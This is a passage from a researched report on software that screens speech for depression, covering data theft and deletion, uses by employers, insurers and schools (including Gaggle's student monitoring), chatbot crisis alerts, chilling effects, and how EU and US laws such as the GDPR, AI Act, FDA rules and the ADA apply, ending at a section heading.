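### Limiting access and deleting data

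A hacker stole patients' therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. In 2020, the hacker demanded money from the company, published some of the notes and then demanded ransoms from individual patients. A similar theft from a monitoring service could expose recordings as well as notes, and people can't change their voices the way they can change a stolen password.

Limiting access to the data reduces the number of people who can misuse it. Clinicians who check flags need access, but billing staff and the software supplier usually don't, and a log can show who opened a record. These measures don't affect screening accuracy, but they fail if a thief gets a clinician's password or the operator decides to use the data for something else.

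In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of sharing customers' email addresses and health questionnaire information with Facebook and other companies for advertising, after promising to keep such data private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. Encryption and strong passwords can't prevent this kind of misuse, because the company sharing the data is allowed to read it.

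Deletion protects against both theft and later changes in how the operator uses the data, as long as it includes backups, the supplier's copies and the scores. An operator that deletes only the audio still has a list of people its software classified as depressed. A service that checks each call separately can delete the scores of unflagged callers the same day, but one that compares people with their own past has to keep months of measurements. The design that might best detect a relapse therefore also leaves the most data exposed to theft.

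## Uses beyond care: employers, insurers, schools and the state

An operator can follow every rule about storage and deletion and still use a depression score for something other than care. If software flags someone as possibly depressed, a nurse has a reason to phone them. But the same flag could lead an employer to expect sick leave, an insurer to expect higher costs, or a police officer to visit.

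Insurers have used speech analysis for mental health, and companies sell it to employers. Journalists have documented harm from similar software that monitors text, but most of the harms people fear from speech monitoring are still predictions.

### Why a score spreads to new uses

New uses often require no new recording equipment. Many call centres already record their calls, so they need only software to screen their staff for depression. The Japanese study tested such software on staff's ordinary conversations with customers.

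Software that screens speech for depression has also become easier to get. When Kintsugi ran its own service, it could require that callers consent. The company has since released its model, so anyone can run it, and Kintsugi can't stop a recruiter from trying it on a job interview. A minute of the applicant's small talk would resemble the model's training data.

Some operators also have little reason to avoid false alarms. A clinic's staff have to check each flag, but an employer can just reject the applicant. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, eight of them depressed, and the software has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 67%, the more pessimistic of the estimates for Kintsugi's earlier software. If the employer rejects everyone flagged, it turns away about five people who are depressed and 31 who aren't. It still has 64 applicants to choose from and never finds out that it was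 wrong about the 31. Most of the five could presumably have done the job too.

### Documented uses of speech analysis

In 2022, Axios reported that hospitals and insurers were installing software to analyse calls, with patients' explicit permission, so that staff could refer people for help. Employers were interested in using it on their staff help lines. An insurer's interests can match the caller's, because treating depression early may cost less than treating it late.

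Fierce Biotech's *Could voice-analyzing AI improve mental healthcare?* describes a plan by Ellipsis Health to add its software, which was used in the health-plan study, to a monitoring platform run by Ceras Health. Many Ceras patients are on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. The software would pick up patients' speech around the clock and report changes to their care teams. The article also gives early results from a clinic where more than 100 patients provided weekly voice samples and "a total of 80 crisis events were averted". Without a comparison group, there is no way to know how many of those crises would have happened without the monitoring.

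*Big Bad Feelings* (Nagy, 2024) describes a product for employers from Aiberry, a startup whose software uses facial movements, voice and language. Employees take an assessment, so this isn't passive monitoring. The employer gets "quantified metrics showing true ROI" (return on investment). Company-wide figures needn't expose anyone, but if a five-person team's figure gets worse just after one member's divorce, their manager can guess whose score changed.

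Vendors also suggest uses in jobs where mistakes are dangerous. In *The Silent Signals of Burnout*, Hsu (2026), the chief medical officer of the voice-analysis company Canary Speech, imagines a pilot who learns just before a long flight that a close friend has died. He asks why an airline shouldn't measure changes in the pilot's voice before boarding. This is a better argument than most for workplace monitoring, because a missed problem could harm passengers. But grief isn't depression, and a test for either doesn't show whether someone can fly safely. Even with a specificity of 95%, a healthy pilot tested before 200 flights a year would get about ten false alarms. If each one cost a day's pay, pilots would soon learn to sound cheerful during the test.

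None of these accounts describes anyone losing a job or insurance because of a speech score. This is only mildly reassuring, because a rejected applicant would probably never hear about the score.

### Documented harms from monitoring students' writing

Much more evidence comes from American schools, where software checks what students write. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, that the company Gaggle monitors about six million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. Its software scans their searches and writing on school devices and accounts, day and night, for signs of problems such as self-harm, bullying and violence. Gaggle employees review what it finds and alert the school if it looks serious. If the danger seems imminent and nobody at the school answers, they may call the police.

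*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students online for schools. Twelve described monitoring students around the clock outside school, but only six mentioned a human review team.

Gaggle's software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in a single year, about a tenth of the district's enrolment. A school counsellor told reporters that the software was good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, and that families often hadn't known. Another counsellor said that even minor alerts gave her a chance to get to know students she hadn't met. The district was paying $328,036 for three years, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor.

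Many alerts are false alarms. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nothing to worry about, including over 200 set off by homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

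Kintsugi's earlier voice software would probably do worse. By the earlier estimates, only 14% to 28% of its flags would be correct in a group where 8% of people are depressed. The comparison is rough because school officials weren't making diagnoses. But a reviewer can see that an alert came from a college essay, and may find nothing to check when a score is based on a flat voice.

Schools have also used alerts for discipline. In 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in an online chat with friends who had been teasing her about her tan. Gaggle's software was monitoring the chat, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the software as intended,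 and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a supplier can't control how a school uses its alerts, and Tennessee law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police.

Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, discusses a court case about a school district that punished a student over an unsent email draft written off campus.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary examinations under a state law that covers people who may endanger themselves or others. Some of these examinations may have prevented a suicide, but the figures don't show how many of the students were at risk. A lawyer from the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

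Monitoring can also reveal information unrelated to danger. When the reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 student documents with the names left in. At least six students had potentially been outed to school staff by what they wrote about their sexuality or gender. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022), some products treat words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as signs of risk. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family.

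Outsiders have trouble finding out how often the software is wrong. The Lawrence figures became public only because the Associated Press requested the district's records. Students there sued over the monitoring and also requested records. The district dropped Gaggle but adopted similar software without a board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). In 2026, a federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith over the students' requests. It has to pay about $113,000 of their legal costs, the newspaper reported in *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*.

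### Whether these alerts help

The most favourable evidence comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint about one of Gaggle's competitors. It compares 65 US counties that used Beacon with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. A gap remained after adjusting for demographic and regional differences.

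The preprint warns against concluding that Beacon caused the difference. Districts that kept paying for the software may also have hired more counsellors, or their students may have coped better with the pandemic for other reasons. A 26% fall would also be a remarkably large effect for one product that probably covered only some of each county's young people. GoGuardian (2025), the company that sells Beacon, writes "We analyzed" when describing the analysis, so it may have been involved in the study.

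Alerts to parents also have some support. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 parents who had received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. Of these parents, 32% first learned of a possible risk from an alert. About three quarters asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts, and 62% said the alert had improved their relationship overall. However, about a quarter thought it had damaged their child's trust in them, and nearly a third restricted the child's phone use, which a teenager could easily take as a punishment.

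These results probably make the alerts look better than they are. The researchers left out parents who weren't worried by the alert, so the survey provides little information about false alarms. They also didn't ask the children.

### Social media, crisis lines and chatbots

Facebook began using software in 2017 to find posts by people who might be suicidal. Its staff review the posts and sometimes ask emergency services to visit. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people over the previous year. That number doesn't show how many were in danger or how many received an unnecessary police visit.

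Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message, provides a clearer example of reuse. It gave anonymised data from its counselling conversations to Loris.ai, a customer-service software company it had helped to create. After Politico reported this in January 2022, the charity said that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms, but it ended the arrangement within days. Sharing the data was a breach of trust even if no texter was identified, because people who text about suicide don't expect their messages to be used for customer-service software.

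Chatbot makers now face similar decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI said in September 2025 that, for privacy reasons, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. The parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself had just sued the company. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said contacting the authorities might be "very reasonable" if a teenager seriously discussed suicide and the company couldn't reach the parents.

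OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's stated policy as of April 2026. OpenAI would notify the police of an imminent and credible risk to other people, and might notify parents who had linked their account to their teenager's if reviewers saw signs of acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option added in May that lets adults choose one person for the company to alert if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT first warns the user that it may alert the contact, and a trained reviewer checks the case. The alert contains no part of the conversation, and the user can remove the contact at any time. Speech monitoring that alerts relatives should offer at least this much control.

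OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many were justified. ChatGPT's alerts to parents may miss many cases. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that 450 prompts set off only two alerts in a test by Common Sense Media, a US child-safety group. OpenAI disputed the findings, and some of the prompts may not have warranted an alert.

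Human review also requires enough staff. OpenAI aims to review possible Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

The state can ask for stored conversations even when the company has raised no alarm. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the earlier 75. A service that stores transcripts of people's phone calls could expect similar requests.

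### Predicted harms from monitoring speech

The table shows what different operators might do with a depression flag. These are predictions, and some of the uses are illegal in some places.

| Operator | Motive | Possible use of a flag | Who suffers if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Fewer absences and accidents | Offer support, reject an applicant or deny a promotion | A worker who may never learn the reason |
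| Health insurer | Lower treatment costs | Offer early treatment, or make life difficult for an expensive member | A member who gets unwanted calls or worse service |
| Life or disability insurer | Fewer claims | Charge more, refuse cover or dispute a claim | A customer who pays more or goes without cover |
| School | Preventing suicide and violence, and avoiding liability | Call a counsellor, the parents or the police | A student who faces questions or punishment |
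| Police or benefits agency | Preventing harm, or reducing spending | Visit someone, demand an assessment or question a claim | A person who has to prove that they are well, or ill |

A missed case can be as harmful as a false alarm. If someone who is too depressed to work claims on their disability insurance, the insurer could point out that its software analyzed three of their calls and detected no sign of depression. The claimant would then have to dispute the result of a test they never agreed to take.

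More accurate software would prevent some of these harms but make others worse. An employer using it would reject fewer healthy applicants by mistake, but could also more reliably avoid hiring people with depression. Greater accuracy therefore does not justify a use that would be wrong even if every flag were correct.

The predictions about schools are the most credible, because schools have already used alerts meant for prevention as grounds for discipline. The evidence about employers and insurers is mostly what vendors offer and what critics fear. A clinic or employer that wants monitoring only for care can make other uses harder. An outside health service can run the software, keep individual results from the employer and delete them quickly, and the contract can forbid any other use.

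### Whether monitored people speak less freely

A chilling effect is when people avoid saying or doing something harmless because someone might be watching. Student Privacy Compass warns that students may hesitate to look for help on school devices. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, told Bryan and Lurye that after learning about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Vancouver counsellor said students find a way around the software once they know it is flagging them.

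Evidence from outside mental health also suggests that people change their behavior when they think they may be watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. But reading about terrorism differs from talking to a nurse, and people probably fear an intelligence agency more than a clinic.

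Some students still write about private matters when they are monitored. Students in Vancouver, Washington, wrote about suicide, heartbreak and eating disorders on monitored laptops, though some may not have known about the monitoring or may have forgotten it. In another Washington district, a middle school student who was possibly being trafficked wrote messages for staff to find through Gaggle. Monitoring can let someone ask for help without starting a conversation.

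The evidence therefore supports an effect on some people but doesn't show how large it would be for speech monitoring. A clinic could get a rough idea by checking whether its nurses record callers' moods in their notes less often after it starts announcing the software.

Guarded speech would also make the software less accurate. Someone who fears being flagged as depressed may avoid mentioning that they aren't sleeping, which removes the best evidence for the language score. They may also try to sound more cheerful, as call-centre staff already do as part of their job. Depressed people have the most to hide, so their speech would probably change more than other people's.

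Suppose depressed people's scores are normally about one standard deviation higher than everyone else's, which gives an AUC of 0.75. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, sensitivity and specificity are both about 68%. If guarded speech halves the gap by lowering only the depressed people's scores, the AUC drops to 0.63 and sensitivity to 50%, while false alarms stay the same. If nervous callers who aren't depressed also speak more slowly and say less, false alarms could rise too.

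An employer that saw fewer staff flagged for depression six months after introducing monitoring could easily conclude that its wellness programme was working, when staff had only learned what not to say. The software should therefore be least reliable where people have the most reason to fear the operator. Studies of volunteers can't reveal this problem, because a volunteer who sounds depressed doesn't risk losing a job.

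### Who decides that someone is depressed

Disability studies examines how societies define and treat disability, including who has the power to apply a label. Nagy, who has a diagnosis of depression, uses this approach to argue that automated detection changes whom a diagnosis is for. People usually seek a diagnosis for their own reasons, such as getting treatment or adjustments at work, or making sense of their lives. Passive monitoring screens people whether or not they want a diagnosis, and the result typically goes to someone else.

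A psychiatrist can also withhold a diagnosis that they think would do more harm than good, choose a less stigmatising one, or wait and listen for longer. Nagy points out that classification software, by contrast, has to sort people into categories. Lin found that small changes to a language model's instructions can greatly alter the share of people it flags, so a supplier could reclassify many of its users in a routine update, even if the users themselves had not changed.

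Monitoring may lead to what Nagy calls "neuropaternalism", in which an institution singles people out as defective and steers them towards assessment and correction. If an employer's software prompts Ruth to seek care and she declines, her manager may see her as uncooperative. Flagging Ruth also implies that the problem lies with her. If half a call centre sounds depressed, the cause may be the shifts or the pay, but an employer with a list of flagged employees may try to treat them instead of changing their working conditions.

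One objection is that people don't always know when they are depressed. Tom thinks he is just tired, and letting him decide whether he is depressed would leave him without help. Nagy acknowledges that clinicians sometimes diagnose people who never asked for it, in places such as emergency rooms and prisons. A questionnaire also sorts people into categories, although they at least supply the answers themselves.

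This reply justifies asking Tom how he is, but not acting on a score without asking him. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that asks students directly. When its software detects a possible risk in what a student types, the chatbot says it is concerned and asks, "did I get that right?" If the student says no, a clinician still reviews the chat within 24 hours, but the student can answer before the school receives an alert.

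The objection is therefore much weaker against a nurse who phones to ask how someone is than against an employer or insurer that acts on the score alone. A monitoring service can partly address it by letting people see that they have been flagged, dispute the flag and have their explanation recorded beside it.

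## Laws and regulators that apply

As of December 2026, no single law in the EU or the US covers software that detects depression from speech. Which general laws apply depends on what the supplier says the software is for, who runs it and where the speaker is, and several apply at once. Someone judging a proposal can ask whether the software is a medical device, whether its output is health data, whether the voice is biometric data, whether the recording is lawful, and whether the law bans this use outright. For a workplace or school, asking the last question first saves time.

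### Whether the software is a medical device

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates speech-monitoring software depends mainly on what the supplier intends it to do. US law defines a medical device as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA therefore regulates a voice model sold to screen patients for depression, but probably not the same model sold to help people practise public speaking.

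Calling the result a "cue" instead of a diagnosis makes little difference to how the FDA categorizes the software. At the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a public hearing on mental health software, FDA official Jay Gupta said the agency's category of mental health diagnostics includes software that helps assess or monitor patients.

A supplier whose device resembles one already on the market can apply to the FDA through the 510(k) process by showing that the two are substantially equivalent. A new type of device with low to moderate risk can go through De Novo review, where the FDA weighs its probable benefits and risks. Gupta's examples of authorised mental health diagnostics were attention tests for ADHD and aids for diagnosing autism in children. None detected depression from speech, so the first supplier to try would probably need De Novo review, and later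 suppliers could then cite its product as a precedent.

Congress exempted software from regulation as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also chooses not to regulate low-risk "general wellness" products. Under its guidance, revised in January 2026, an app may claim to help people relax or manage everyday stress, but not to detect depression. Another exemption covers some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can check the reasons for the advice and the software does not analyse medical signals. A score based on the sound of someone's voice would have trouble meeting either condition.

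*How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, criticizes many companies for using these exemptions, or a disclaimer about diagnosis, to sell what are in effect clinical tools. Buyers should compare the disclaimer with the sales pitch. If the seller advertises the product as a way to find depressed patients, the disclaimer means little, because the FDA can take advertising into account.

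The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease, but not software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before the supplier can add the CE mark and sell it.

### Why Kintsugi closed without an FDA decision

Kintsugi spent about four years preparing for De Novo review and announced its closure on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory's *Kintsugi shuts down, opens depression detection voice AI*. Chang's closing statement that the company had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance" can be misread to mean that it got clearance. Other reports that it failed to get clearance in time can also be misread, as meaning that the FDA refused.

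The FDA did neither. Kintsugi's slides list four one-hour meetings between 2022 and 2025, all "pre-submissions", in which a company gets advice before applying. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes the company's De Novo submission as "upcoming" in November 2025, three months before the company closed. Innolitics writes that Kintsugi never got to file. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) quotes Chang and reports that the money ran out while the company was waiting for its final submission. Even if Kintsugi had filed the day after the November meeting, a decision by February would have been unlikely, since the FDA's target for De Novo review is 150 days.

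The company had spent more than $16 million on the FDA process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish, according to Chang's figures in Nico's *4 Years in Limbo*. During a government shutdown in October 2025, the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee, according to McCarty's *US federal shutdown bites FDA* (2025). The shutdown lasted six weeks, so it explains little of the four-year delay.

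Chang told the committee that waiting a hundred days or more for each round of feedback is very hard on a startup, and she told Hart that much of the time went on teaching the regulator about AI. She also argued that the FDA was judging the software against an unreliable standard, clinicians' interviews. Because these often disagree, she said, even a perfect model might show a sensitivity and specificity of only 75%.

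Part of the case that the evidence was not yet sufficient comes from Kintsugi itself. According to its slides, the 2025 meeting was about how to design studies of clinical utility (whether the result helps clinicians), precision (whether the software gives consistent answers) and human factors (whether people use it correctly). So the company was still planning part of its evidence in its last year. Its main published accuracy results came from online volunteers and were measured against a questionnaire.

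Chang also told the committee that the software was "language-agnostic", but the model Kintsugi released a few months later is only for English. She presented being "invisible to the patient" as an advantage of the software, but Gupta had told the same meeting that the FDA considers whether patients know how a device works and which of their data it uses.

Others at the meeting wanted the FDA to be stricter. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that De Novo review of generative AI tools for mental health should require randomised trials. She was not discussing Kintsugi.

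Chang's complaint about slow feedback is reasonable, because the FDA could answer questions faster without accepting weaker evidence. But faster answers would not have supplied the missing studies, and clearance in early 2026 would have been premature based on what Kintsugi had made public. The FDA doesn't seem to have changed its approach since. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, found no new guidance after the November meeting as of 29 September 2026.

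Releasing the model did not make it an authorised device. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the records of training and testing that regulators expect. A company selling a screening tool based on Kintsugi's model would probably have to add its own data and validation. Chang played down the risk of misuse because the organisations with the most to gain from misusing the model also "face the highest barriers to actually deploying it". Many of those barriers are legal for employers and insurers.

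### Whether a depression score is health data

In the EU, a depression flag is almost certainly health data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data as personal data that reveal someone's physical or mental health. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the extra protection for sensitive data also covers information that someone can infer indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, so Ruth's flag is health data even though she isn't depressed.

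The GDPR forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which a caller must give by a clear statement, not just by staying on the line. Another covers preventive medicine and diagnosis by professionals who have a duty of confidentiality. A clinic could rely on this second exception without asking for consent, but it would have to show that the monitoring was necessary, which is difficult if a questionnaire would serve the same purpose.

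Large-scale monitoring also requires a written risk assessment before it starts. If a computer alone makes an important decision about someone, such as refusing them insurance, it can use health data only with that person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In the US, whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to the score depends on who holds it. HIPAA covers health plans, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle data for them. It doesn't cover an employer's staff records or most apps that people download for themselves. Organisations it covers can use health information for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking, so Ruth's health plan could argue that HIPAA allows it to analyse her call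 without her permission.

The Affordable Care Act stops health insurers from charging people more because they have depression. It does not apply to life or disability insurance.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that HIPAA doesn't cover if they deceive people or treat them unfairly, as it did with BetterHelp. In 2024, the FTC accused Cerebral, an online mental health company, of giving the data of nearly 3.2 million people to firms such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and to stop using health information for most advertising. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps to tell users if the app shares their data without permission.

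The FTC can order a company to delete models built from improperly used data, as well as the data itself. In 2021, it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A supplier that trains a depression model on calls it had no right to use could face the same order. But these cases depend largely on broken promises or missing consent, so the FTC has a harder time pursuing a company that openly describes what it does.

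Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers from other data, and specifically includes inferences made by algorithms or machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data are needed to provide a service the person asked for. People can sue companies that violate the act. It excludes data protected by HIPAA and people acting as employees, so it would protect a phone app's users but not call-centre staff.

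California's privacy law covers employees. Under regulations that took effect in 2026, many businesses must complete a risk assessment if they systematically observe staff, applicants or students and use software to infer things such as their health.

### Whether the voice is biometric data

Under the GDPR, biometric data get extra protection only if the operator uses them to identify someone. That covers a stored voice profile of the user's husband that lets the software recognise and exclude him, but not measuring pauses to estimate depression. The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, without requiring identification, so pitch and pauses can be biometric data under the Act even when they aren't under the GDPR.

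The best-known American law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Before a company collects a "voiceprint", it must explain the purpose in writing and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. The act exempts information that a company captures from patients in a healthcare setting. Texas also requires notice and consent for voiceprints, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

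A recording is not automatically a voiceprint, but a supplier's argument that it measures mood rather than identity could fail in court. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a customer's lawsuit over drive-through ordering software that allegedly analysed features such as pitch and volume. A claimant could also cite the finding by Yeh, Sun and colleagues that a model trained to detect depression can often identify the speaker.

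### Whether the recording is lawful

US federal law allows recording a conversation if one participant consents. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's consent for private conversations. A company that takes calls from across the country should therefore follow the stricter rule.

An always-on home device can break even the federal rule, which requires consent from at least one person in the conversation. If Ruth has agreed to the monitoring, the device may record her talking to a friend. But if she goes upstairs and it records her husband talking to the friend, nobody in that conversation has consented.

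The software supplier may need callers' permission separately from the company that uses its software. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called several companies alleged that Google had listened in through its call-centre software. A federal court in California let the case proceed because Google was allegedly able to use the calls for its own purposes, which could make it an outsider to the conversation rather than a tool of the company they had called. A supplier that uses customers' calls to improve its product could face the same claim, though a contract that actually prevents such use reduces the risk.

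In Europe, national laws on recording apply alongside the GDPR. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The GDPR also restricts reusing recordings for a purpose incompatible with the original one, so a notice that calls are recorded for "quality and training" is a poor basis for depression screening.

In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, for a practice similar to monitoring speech for depression. The bank used AI to analyse recorded customer calls for signs of emotion, then used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. It had told customers about the recording but not about the analysis.

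### Whether the law bans this use outright

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to systems that use biometric data, such as the sound of a voice. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Depression is an illness, so detecting it may not count as inferring an emotion under the EU AI Act. The act's preamble lists emotions such as sadness, anger and shame, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, but doesn't mention depression. The European Commission addresses depression directly in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the Commission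 reads the medical exception narrowly and considers that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education remains prohibited.

The guidelines aren't binding, and a supplier could still argue in court that depression isn't an emotion. But the supplier would then be describing its product as a test for an illness, which makes it a medical device. An occupational health doctor using a certified device with an employee who came for help would have a better claim to the medical exception than an employer monitoring everyone.

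A supplier might get around the ban by transcribing calls and scoring only the words. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban doesn't cover systems that infer emotions from written text without using biometric data. It's unclear whether this exemption includes transcripts of speech. If it does, the loophole would be large, because words can reveal depression at least as well as sound.

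The guidelines also seem to allow emotion recognition for training staff if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) points out that this exemption is not in the act itself. A depression score also has little to do with training staff to handle customers.

The AI Act permits emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and test accuracy. For example, a supplier whose training data included few men would have to look for and address the resulting errors. Operators will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and, if they use it at work, tell staff beforehand.

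An EU amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main deadline for these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, the National Law Review reported. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a later deadline of August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation did not delay the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them. That duty is one of the transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

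| Applies from | Rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is analysing them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for permitted emotion recognition, and for AI that evaluates staff or sets prices for life and health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI medical devices that need independent assessment |

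The US has no equivalent federal ban, but the Americans with Disabilities Act sets similar limits for employers with at least 15 staff. They can't require employees to have a medical examination or ask whether they have a disability, unless this is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Before making a job offer, they can't do either at all. A recruiter who secretly ran Kintsugi's model on an interview would probably break this rule.

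Software that listens to ordinary calls could count as a medical examination, because courts consider what a test can reveal. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a personality test was a medical examination because it could help to reveal mental illness, even though the employer said it was only assessing personality. That reasoning applies more strongly to a depression score. The Americans with Disabilities Act also protects someone whose employer wrongly believes they are disabled, so Ruth might have a claim if her manager dismissed her because the software wrongly flagged her as depressed.

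The act does allow voluntary medical examinations as part of a staff health programme. The employer can't punish people who refuse, and must keep the results confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files.

A 2025 Illinois law on AI in therapy forbids licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", which seems to rule out speech monitoring in their sessions. In schools, the US Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires parental consent before certain federally funded programmes make a pupil take part in an evaluation that reveals psychological problems. It is less clear how this requirement applies to software running in the background.

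### One call centre in Dublin and one in Chicago

Suppose a company with call centres in Dublin and Chicago wants to use software to analyse its agents' side of customer calls, estimate each week who is depressed, and flag those agents to a wellbeing manager. All agents must take part.

| Question | Dublin | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a medical device? | Yes, if the supplier says it detects depression, so it needs a CE mark | Yes, on the same condition, so it needs FDA authorisation |
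| Is the output health data? | Yes, and consent from staff is unlikely to be valid | HIPAA doesn't apply, but disability law requires confidentiality |
| Is the voice biometric data? | Yes under the AI Act, and under the GDPR if the software identifies agents by voice | Possibly, so the company should get written releases |
| Is the recording lawful? | Permission to record for quality purposes doesn't cover this | Secretly recording a private call requires everyone's consent |
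| Does the law ban this use? | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Probably, because it is compulsory and hard to justify as a business necessity |

The company should drop the plan in Dublin. Getting its agents' consent wouldn't make it legal, because the AI Act's ban has no exception for consent. The GDPR also requires consent to be freely given, and regulators doubt that staff can freely refuse their employer.

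In Chicago, the company could make the programme voluntary and pay an outside health service to run it without showing managers individual results. That would remove the main objection under disability law. The company would still need an authorised device, written releases and a message telling customers about the recording and analysis.

The legal position would change again if the company monitored customers instead of agents. According to CMS, the EU ban doesn't cover a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice. But the company would have to tell each Dublin customer about the analysis and get their explicit consent to a depression score, and a broadband company would struggle to explain why it wanted one. In Chicago, the employment rules would no longer apply, so customers would have less protection from the company than its staff have.

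## Weighing errors against privacy in four designs

A clinic that may lawfully monitor its patients' calls still has to decide whether finding some depressed patients is worth analysing everyone's conversations. Some features of a monitoring system improve accuracy at the expense of privacy, but others reduce errors while exposing very little, or expose people while hardly reducing errors.

### Where fewer errors cost privacy

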